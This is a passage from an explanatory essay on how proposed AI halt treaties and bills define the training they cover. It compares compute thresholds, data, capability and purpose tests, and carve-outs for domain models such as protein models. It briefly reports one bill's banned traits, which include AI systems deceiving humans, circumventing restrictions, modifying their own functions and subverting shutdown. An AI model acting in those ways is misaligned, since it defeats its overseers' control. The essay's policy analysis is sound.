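# How an AI Halt Agreement Could Define General-Purpose Training: Compute, Data, Capability and Purpose Tests

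## What does a halt on AI training have to define?

A halt agreement is a treaty or law that stops or caps the training of more capable AI models, for a fixed time or indefinitely. No such agreement is in force, but researchers and campaign groups have drafted several. Most are meant to be narrow, since hospitals, weather services and carmakers also train AI models, and few people who fear advanced AI want to stop them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text that would ban large training runs but still allow self-driving cars and medical technology. Any such agreement has to separate covered training, which it forbids or puts under supervision, from training it leaves alone. It may also contain carve-outs, which are written exceptions for specific kinds of training it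 would otherwise cover.

### Training runs and their size

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a structure called an architecture. In a training run, computers feed the model data and adjust the parameters step by step to reduce its errors. Scher and colleagues define training broadly, as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, so it includes brief adjustments to an old model as well as the first run.

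Pre-training is the first large training run, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge dataset. Post-training is any later training of that model, such as training on examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, all further training of models that predate the agreement counts as post-training. Developers have already published the parameters of many such models, so nobody can stop people from using them, but inspectors could still prevent large modifications.

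Post-training has quickly become more important. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much computation as pre-training, and advised regulators to measure pre-training alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, found that improvements increasingly came from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A definition that covered only pre-training would therefore miss a growing part of what makes models more capable.

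The usual measure of a run's size is FLOP, short for floating-point operations: the count of arithmetic steps that the training takes. One NVIDIA A100, a chip built for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 of them in a week at full speed, by Heim and Koessler's calculation. For most current models a simple formula gives a fair estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the small units, such as word fragments, into which developers split the data. *Apertus* (2025), in its more detailed tally, puts the pre-training of an open language model with 70 billion parameters at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the Safety Report, as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

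An agreement must also define how to count operations, because no standard method exists. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) treats the formula above as a lower bound on the true count. Chips can also work with shorter or longer numbers, and a developer might switch to shorter ones to make a run look smaller. Scher and colleagues address this by converting operations to a standard 16-bit format or counting them as performed, whichever gives the higher total.

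### The same machinery for text and proteins

A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, a definition close to the one in EU law. A domain model serves one field or task, such as weather forecasting or protein design. The two are often easy to tell apart as finished products but much harder in a data centre, as two models with a shared ancestry show.

GLM-130B is a general-purpose language model in English and Chinese with 130 billion parameters, small by present standards. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (*GLM-130B*, 2022) trained it on 400 billion tokens of text and tested it on more than a hundred benchmark tasks. Its domain-specific counterpart is xTrimoPGLM-100B, which Chen, Cheng and colleagues (*xTrimoPGLM*, 2024) trained on some 940 million protein sequences. It predicts properties of proteins, such as their stability, and proposes new proteins.

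Both teams trained on 96 NVIDIA DGX servers with eight A100 chips each. Both models are transformers, the architecture behind most leading AI systems, and both use the same variety, the General Language Model. Three researchers co-wrote both papers, and Zhipu.AI, which helped build the language model, supplied the computing for the protein model. The formula gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for the language model, GLM-130B, and about twice that, 6 × 10^23, for the protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B.

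The training method is also the same. In self-supervised learning, the model learns by filling in hidden parts of a sequence. The data supply the right answers, so nobody has to label anything by hand. GLM-130B trains on passages of text, and xTrimoPGLM trains on chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, with each amino acid written as a letter. In a common variant, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. *ProtGPT2 is a deep unsupervised language model for protein design* describes a model trained this way on proteins. The method works in so many fields because, as *Nature Language Model* points out, small molecules, materials, proteins and DNA can all be written as sequences.

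An inspector with access only to the chips, the architecture and the FLOP count would thus have no good way to tell the two runs apart. The inspector could tell at a glance from the training data, or by testing the finished models. Chen and colleagues note that a language model can take on many kinds of task, which protein models could not, because people can phrase both the task and the answer as text.

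That contrast is already becoming less clear. The Nature Language Model designs molecules and materials from written instructions, and Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trion-1*, combine language, protein sequence and protein structure in one model. Experts also disagree about the older cases. The Safety Report lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, and the biology model Evo 2 as general-purpose AI because users can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, focus instead on whether a model had self-supervised training without a specific task in view, though they grant that some self-supervised systems serve only one task. A treaty that banned the training of "general-purpose AI" and relied on expert usage to define the term could ban the protein research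 its drafters meant to allow.

### Four tests, and when they give an answer

Drafters can define the training that a halt covers in four main ways. A compute threshold covers every run above a set number of FLOP. A data-composition test classifies a run by the contents of its training data, and a closely related output-type test classifies it by what the model can produce, such as language or images. A capability test classifies a model by measuring what it can do. A declared-purpose rule relies on the developer's stated use, with or without checks.

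These tests do not become available at the same moment.

| Test | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Estimate from model size and data | Running count | Final total |
| Data or output type | Inspection of the dataset and design | Comparison of the data in use with those declared | Inspection of records and outputs |
| Capability | Forecast only | Trials of unfinished versions | Trials of the finished model |
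| Declared purpose | Developer's statement | Comparison of the run with the statement | Observation of actual use |

The first column matters most for a halt, which aims to prevent certain models from ever existing. Once trained, a model is a file that people can copy. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires more intrusive measures.

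Compute works well here because a large run costs millions of dollars, so developers already calculate its size in advance to set a budget. Figures taken from the chips during a run need more careful interpretation. GLM-130B's 768 chips, running at full speed from 6 May to 3 July 2022, could have performed about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly four times what the formula gives for the training. A treaty has to specify whether it limits the operations the chips could have performed or the operations the formula gives for training.

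Inspectors can also read a dataset before training if the developer hands it over. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires this for supervised runs. The developer must submit all code, all data and a FLOP estimate, and can't start training until the inspectors approve in writing. This procedure doesn't suit reinforcement learning well, because the model generates much of its own training data during the run.

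Scher and colleagues would have preferred a capability test, but they fell back on compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. Their draft still uses capability as a check during training. The supervising body may ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through, and may pause the run if it finds worrying abilities in them, though by then a model with some of those abilities already exists.

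A declaration of purpose is available earliest, before the developer has gathered any data. But it describes an intention, and the finished model may have uses that the developer never mentioned. Post-training makes this problem worse and also affects the other tests, since a model that passed as a domain model in March may no longer qualify as one by June. The obvious remedy would be to test again after every change, but Heim and Koessler considered repeated measurement impractical because many different companies fine-tune the same model many times.

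### Two kinds of error

A definition is over-inclusive when it catches harmless work. People then lose the science and products that work would have produced, and inspectors spend effort on runs that were never dangerous. If a treaty had stopped xTrimoPGLM-100B because of its size, biologists would have lost a tool for studying and designing proteins, and the world would have been no safer from a runaway language model. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities first among the drawbacks of their plan.

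A definition is under-inclusive if it misses dangerous work. This can happen by accident, when a model turns out more capable than anyone expected at its size. It can also happen deliberately, because a developer who has read the treaty can plan a training run to fall just outside its wording. If the treaty names a technique, people can switch to another. Scher and colleagues rejected a ban on machine learning alone partly because they feared it would push researchers towards new methods that the ban didn't cover but that would still lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at every mental task). Exemptions for biology or driving can also let developers evade the halt if inspectors cannot tell real applicants from false ones.

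How to balance the two errors depends on how much harm a single miss would do. Suppose a type of run brings a benefit b but has a probability p of leading to a catastrophe with a loss L. In expected-value terms, forbidding it is worthwhile when p × L is greater than b. If L is a million times b, any p above one in a million is enough. Someone who believes that one forbidden model could end human life will put L higher still, and will accept a great deal of lost science to avoid one miss. Scher and colleagues reason this way. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though several states outside it acquired nuclear weapons, but they argue that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, so they set their limits low and let the Director-General of their proposed treaty's technical body approve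 exceptions.

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic but dispute the estimates that go into it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that experts disagree about how likely or how near a loss of human control is. In February 2026 the Safety Report judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities for it but were improving in relevant areas. Someone who thinks p is tiny, or who expects that people could notice and repair the damage, would see the protein model as a definite loss and the averted catastrophe as mostly a guess. A more general worry is that a large enough L justifies banning almost anything whose risk is not exactly zero.

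Wang and colleagues argue that size and compute are poor proxies for the many harms that different applications cause, and that law should target uses and impacts instead of models' technical properties. They do not discuss halts, but their view gives the sceptic another argument. A training run that the definition fails to cover matters less if the rules on lending, hiring or housing still apply to whatever people do with the model. This is persuasive for harms that arise in a regulated use, but it does little to address the danger that Scher and colleagues have in mind, a system that escapes control before any regulator sees it in use.

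The disagreement leads to opposite advice about where to set a limit. Heim and Koessler hold that, other things equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. They treat the threshold as a first filter, where a developer caught by mistake files reports and runs evaluations, and closer review then clears the model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, go further and argue that compute is too imperfect a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. A halt based on a compute threshold uses it for that decision, and a harmless project above the threshold could proceed only under an exemption. Scher and colleagues nonetheless set their outright ban at 10^24 FLOP, less than many existing models used in training. Four of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) give a number for such a ban, and the numbers span a thousandfold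 range, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

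## What do existing halt proposals cover, and what do they exempt?

In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's leading language model at the time, for at least six months. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the summary of a later American bill, quotes this request. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

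The letter did not define "more powerful". If it meant a larger training run, outsiders could not calculate the threshold, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took. If it meant greater ability, somebody would have to choose which tasks to compare. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, for example, does specialised work that GPT-4 was not built for, but it can't write a letter or fix a program. The letter also left unclear whether training GPT-4 itself a little further would have counted. These gaps mattered little in a public appeal, because readers knew which few companies the signatories had in mind, but a treaty can't rely on that shared understanding.

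Legislative drafters have since quoted the line without settling its meaning. The March draft of the data centre bill (Senate Legislative Counsel, 2026) repeats it among the reasons for acting but regulates construction. Its definition of an AI data centre starts with buildings, equipment and fixed items such as server racks. This definition avoids the word "powerful", but it doesn't distinguish one kind of training from another, because a protein model and a chatbot can run in the same building on the same servers.

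### A draft treaty with numbers

The fullest attempt to replace the letter's phrase with numbers is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. Their proposed agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which inspectors would monitor, but not for smaller runs. Post-training would have a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

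At full speed, 53 A100 chips would reach the lower limit, where supervision begins, in a week and the upper limit, where the ban begins, in a little under two years. xTrimoPGLM-100B used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is sixty times the lower limit but still below the upper one, so its makers could have trained it with permission. If they had used twice as much data, they would have needed an exemption from the ban.

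Several well-known general-purpose models are just above the ban's compute threshold. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Governments could change the limits while negotiating the agreement or after it took effect.

The post-training ceiling would limit how far a general-purpose model could be adapted to one field, such as medicine. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning takes 1% of the compute used in pre-training. At that rate, fine-tuning the language model Apertus would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which the agreement would allow with approval. Fine-tuning a model that took 10^26 FLOP to pre-train would take 10^24 FLOP, ten times the ceiling. A hospital supplier could therefore adapt a mid-sized older model in the usual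 way, but could make only much lighter changes to the largest models.

A supervised run must also use approved methods, such as those on a list, and inspectors would treat a novel algorithm as evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues restrict research because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation, so a FLOP limit alone would gradually become less effective. The approved-methods rule could seriously hinder domain-specific work, where researchers often design an architecture around their subject. Article VIII gives them some relief by permitting application-specific research, but a team with a new design for predicting protein structures might lawfully develop it at small scale and then have to wait for approval before using it in a run of 10^23 FLOP.

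The agreement also prohibits any concentration of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (NVIDIA's successor to the A100) outside monitored facilities, regardless of the size of any training run. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A university with three eight-chip H100 servers in one room would have to move some of them or accept monitoring, even if it used them only to forecast the weather.

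### Who grants the carve-outs

Article IV allows carve-outs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. Evaluations are included because testers sometimes train a model further to find out what it could do if misused. A training run with a carve-out may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

These are examples, and the agreement can extend the same treatment to other activities. It does not define the limits of each category. "Medical technology" could mean a model that finds tumours in scans, or a huge language model that talks to patients and shares most of its abilities with an ordinary chatbot. Because the label covers both, the outcome depends on the judgement of whoever decides whether a particular project is safe.

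Two versions of the treaty give that decision to different people. In a version published online, an executive council must approve a carve-out by a two-thirds vote, and the Director-General of the inspecting agency must deem the activity safe. In the later paper, the technical body grants the carve-out, subject to veto. The difference matters when governments disagree or do nothing. A driving company would stay banned under the online version unless two-thirds of the council voted for its carve-out, but under the paper's version it could proceed once the technical body agreed, as long as no one vetoed the decision.

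The paper's council begins with only two members, the United States and China, so a two-thirds rule would require unanimity. Either government could then block a carve-out that mainly helped the other's industry just by withholding its vote. With a veto, either could still block it, but would have to do so openly. The paper's arrangement is probably better for developers of domain models, though it relies heavily on the technical body to recognise a general-purpose project presented as a medical one.

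The versions also differ on how supervised runs are approved. The paper requires written approval. The online version treats 30 days without a response from the inspectors as approval, although they can extend the deadline as often as they like and the developer's government can only appeal against excessive delay. It also says a carve-out may create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would then need a reason to refuse a medical model covered by a carve-out, while other developers would still have to persuade them to approve a run.

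Developers have a strong reason to apply for authorisation because, under Article II, unauthorised training beyond the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. A weather service that crossed 10^24 FLOP through a miscalculation would face the same presumption as a secret superintelligence project, and Scher and colleagues contemplate countermeasures ranging from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project. The presumption is hard on honest mistakes, but without it inspectors would have to prove what a developer intended, and any violator could claim to have been training a weather model.

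### Proposals with higher limits

Three other proposals from 2025 set higher limits: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the figures in *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training regulated above | Post-training | Hardware |
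|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | Forbidden above 10^23 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Licence for changes that increase capability | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second; forbidden above 10^19 |
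| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | No figure | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second; forbidden above 10^20 |

The largest training runs of 2025 probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The limits proposed by Scher and Al Ramiah would have forbidden these runs, while those proposed by Miotti and Aguirre would have allowed them under licence. Miotti's and Aguirre's compute limits would therefore cap future growth but leave existing practice largely intact.

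For domain-specific models, a high compute limit achieves much of what an explicit exemption would. xTrimoPGLM-100B used about a seventeenth of 10^25 FLOP. None of the three proposals would have restricted the run for its size, and no official would have had to decide whether protein research deserved an exception. A 10^25 limit would also exempt moderately sized general-purpose models such as Apertus, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which someone who shares Scher's fears would want the limit to cover.

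Above 10^25 FLOP, the proposals treat domain developers differently. Koopmanschap and Barten's survey of enforcement policies lists neither developer licences nor approval before training for Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal, so a very large protein model would seem to have no way through. The proposals by Miotti and Aguirre include both. Their licences would let the same project continue up to 10^27 FLOP, though a chatbot developer could apply for one too. These two proposals mostly give domain developers room to train larger models, under compute limits that depend little on the field.

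The hardware limits restrict some of the training that the compute thresholds would allow. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for hardware equivalent to about 320 A100s running at full speed. xTrimoPGLM-100B was trained on 768 A100s, so its developers would have needed a licence for their computers even though the training run was far too small to need one. Aguirre's hardware threshold is ten times higher, and the same machines would not have reached it. Miotti and colleagues also cap hardware speed at 10^19 operations a second, at which a training run would take more than three years of continuous computing to reach their limit of 10^27 operations.

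Miotti and colleagues require a licence for post-training when a modification increases a model's capabilities, with no FLOP threshold. This could cover an effective modification that uses less compute than Scher's ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. It could also cover a hospital that makes its diagnostic model more accurate, since that would ordinarily count as an increase in capability. A workable version would have to define which capabilities count and how large an increase triggers the requirement.

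### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre's essay also contains a criterion based on the kind of system, defined by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal with little human direction, generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, and intelligence is how well it performs them. Aguirre considers systems with a high degree of all three the most dangerous, and would impose stricter rules and liability as a system combines more of them.

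A self-driving car acts on its own and may drive very well, but it can't do anything else. xTrimoPGLM-100B is highly competent within biology but does nothing until a researcher runs it. A translation model may deal with every subject people write about, but it has no goals to pursue. Each of these systems lacks at least one of the three properties, while an agent that can plan a business, write its software, hire contractors and keep going for weeks without instructions has all of them.

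This protects domain models better than a list of favoured industries does. The protein model escapes the strictest category because of its own properties, and a company could not move a general agent into a lower category just by calling it medical technology. The criterion is also narrower than a ban on general-purpose models, because a general and highly capable system can stay out of the top category if it lacks autonomy.

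That last feature is a weakness in a rule about training. Developers can add autonomy late, by connecting a finished language model to tools and letting it run in a loop, sometimes with no further training. A model that lacked one of the three properties when inspectors approved it could gain it within days. The properties also come in degrees, so a treaty would need a cut-off for each, and a model's abilities are hard to measure. Perhaps for this reason, Aguirre also proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which inspectors can apply without deciding how autonomous a system is.

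### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most prominent halt bill in the United States also combines compute and capability tests. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It has not become law, and in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

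The bill from Sanders and Casar has defined superintelligence in two ways. The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), but they did publish a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary defines superintelligence as a system with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and it includes any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the later bill text sets a higher threshold, requiring that the system beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

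The difference is large, because the best models of 2026 arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks, but it is harder to argue that they beat people in most. The phrase about easy modification matters for a halt too, because it would cover a pre-trained model that needed only some post-training to show its capabilities. Both forms of the definition also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it performs on other tasks.

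Besides this permanent ban, the bill would temporarily pause advanced AI. The sponsors' section-by-section summary, as Stan reports it, defines advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as Al Ramiah's. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public.

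The sponsors' one-page summary lists no exemption for medicine, driving or any other field. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". The pause would indeed not apply to smaller projects such as xTrimoPGLM-100B, which is well below the limit of 10^25 operations. A medical model above that limit would have to wait for the department like any other model of that size.

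Another prohibition in the bill may affect domain work more. It outlaws systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes the first as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

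Any one of six traits is enough to bring a system under this bill's ban, so a developer would have to show that it has none of them. Aguirre's strictest category requires three properties together, so a system that lacks any one falls outside it. The bill's reported wording also sets no minimum size. A modest biological model built for vaccine research could be banned if it also gave real help to someone designing a pathogen, even at a scale that Scher's treaty might approve. Whether that is an error depends on the ban's purpose, because such a model may be a real biological danger but is hardly a step towards a machine that outthinks people at everything.

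### The dispute over existing models

The bill's critics have focused on general-purpose systems already in use. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw today's leading AI by its sponsors' own account. The sponsors said in a September press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits. It bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, including for internal use, so a company could not comply merely by withdrawing its product from sale.

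Schlangen also cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling means research has "greatly" accelerated, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

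The ban on automating the process of AI research could be read more narrowly, as covering only systems that take over all of it. It would then exempt a system that writes code while people choose the experiments. But the sponsors have described current models as able to automate research, and a prosecutor could quote them against this reading. The phrase "could lead to" does not narrow the ban either, since almost any advance in general ability could eventually lead to superintelligence.

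The sponsors' closest thing to an answer is Casar's assurance, given two months before Schlangen's article, that not all AI would stop. It addresses the pause more than the list of traits. The one-page summary from Sanders and Casar suggests a fuller reply. They would have the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. This implies that they mean to cover existing systems and expect developers to repair many of them. That policy is coherent, and someone who thinks current models are dangerous would not consider it over-inclusive. But it fits poorly with a ban on possession unless the law gives owners time to make the repairs.

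Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving existing models in use and restricting what people may do to them next. This leaves in place whatever danger those models already pose. The Sanders-Casar list does not, but developers may struggle to tell where its boundary lies. Individuals who violate it face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Reason notes that the criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A cautious laboratory might drop a lawful project because it could not be sure that the finished model would lack every listed trait.

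In November 2026 Casar called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the term once and never defines it. A separate bill would need a definition that makes clear, for instance, whether the ban covers an assistant that helps human researchers work faster, or a program that automatically tunes the next version of a weather model.

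## Can a compute threshold separate frontier training from domain work?

A compute threshold defines covered training by comparing the number of operations in a run with a limit. The usual estimate is FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the chips use about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one to multiply and one to add, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The arithmetic is the same whether the token stands for part of a word or an amino acid.

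### The same number for proteins and prose

The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B has 100 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 1 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey by a research group that tracks AI training, gives the same figure. A text model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens of English would also take 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Real language models of that era used similar amounts of compute. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Galactica-120B, a language model trained mostly on text but also on protein databases, used more than 10^23. A FLOP count measures the scale of a training run and doesn't show what subject the model was trained on.

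The count also depends on conventions that a treaty would have to specify. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the base of DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25, eighteen times as much, because it would include operations that the chips never performed.

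Estimating compute from the hardware can also change the legal result. Epoch AI dates the training of xTrimoPGLM-100B from 18 January to 30 June 2023. In that time, its 768 A100 chips could have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 operations at full speed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban the run if inspectors used that figure, but would allow it with approval if they used the formula.

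### Why drafters choose it anyway

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, defends using a compute threshold in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so it is unlikely to cross the limit by accident. Inspectors can check the figure by monitoring chips, without relying on the developer's description of the project.

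The check works because performing a large number of operations takes many chips or a long time. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher's draft leaves unmonitored, would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, where supervision begins, and 730 days to perform 10^24. These figures assume that every chip runs at full speed. At 40% of full speed, which is closer to ordinary practice, the same cluster would take about 18 days and five years. Someone trying to evade the ban with a small hidden cluster would have to keep it running and hidden for years.

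A compute threshold also keeps the number of developers to watch small, because larger training runs cost more. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at around $100 million, and counts fewer than ten developers that appeared to have passed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024. No test based on subject matter would narrow the field as quickly, since thousands of laboratories work with text.

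The link between compute and ability is looser. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall along regular curves, called scaling laws, as training compute rises. These curves hold only while methods and data quality stay fixed, and a model's practical skills can't be inferred from its error rate. MIRI therefore describes its limits as a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with methods that predate the agreement, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with methods developed illegally afterwards.

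### How fast a fixed limit ages

Both gambles get worse as training becomes more efficient. The standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models fell about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP will achieve in three years what takes 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, today. That is above the 10^25 FLOP limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed for their ban, so a training run well under an unchanged limit could match one that the ban would prohibit today.

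*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three other estimates in the same range, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, which imply that the compute requirement halves every six to eight months. But most of this evidence concerns pre-training, and newer analyses that include post-training find faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025. For each score level on a set of benchmarks, it measured how quickly the compute used by the smallest training run to reach that level fell. The median decline across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was a factor of 20, with a range from 2 to 200.

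Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these estimates and arrives at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Its example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the rate | Today's equivalent of a 10^24 run made in three years | Time until a 10^24 run equals a 10^26 run of today |
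|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^27 FLOP | 2 years |
| 20× | MIRI's overall guess | 8 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.5 years |
| 60× | MIRI's weighted average | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.1 years |

The last two rows show what the rates would imply if they continued, and they are not forecasts. In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. Removing both lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16, and the reader withdrew that claim. Other complaints remained. The results for single levels ranged from almost no progress to a factor in the tens of thousands, and developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, which makes later models look better than they are.

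DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a general-purpose model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The same reader nevertheless predicted that within a year somebody would match its score with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B used in 2023. If so, no compute limit could forbid the new general-purpose model and allow the protein model.

These rates describe how little compute a developer needs to reproduce abilities that another model already has. One way to do so is distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for known abilities but doesn't let a developer surpass the best existing model with the same compute. Scher's draft already lets people keep using existing models, so a low-compute copy of one adds less danger than a new and stronger model would. The slower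 rates in the table are probably the better guide for preventing superintelligence, while the faster ones matter more for keeping present abilities from spreading.

A halt might slow the ageing of a compute threshold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for a reported 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. Combined with estimates from other papers, their results explained less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Most of the rest seemed to come from changes that help more as runs get larger. For example, an older architecture, the LSTM, needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

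Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that saves 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If real techniques behave like this, part of the measured yearly efficiency gain came from building bigger runs, and a compute cap would stop that part. From the results of Gundlach and colleagues, Epoch AI derives a 2.23-fold efficiency gain per year for runs of 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, it would take nearly six years before a run within a 10^24 limit could match one of 10^26 today. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the 10^23 figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. It gives some reason to hope that a limit would stay effective for longer, but it is a poor basis for setting one in a treaty.

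### The jump in pretraining loss

The newest data are OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before post-training, predicts text it has not seen. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

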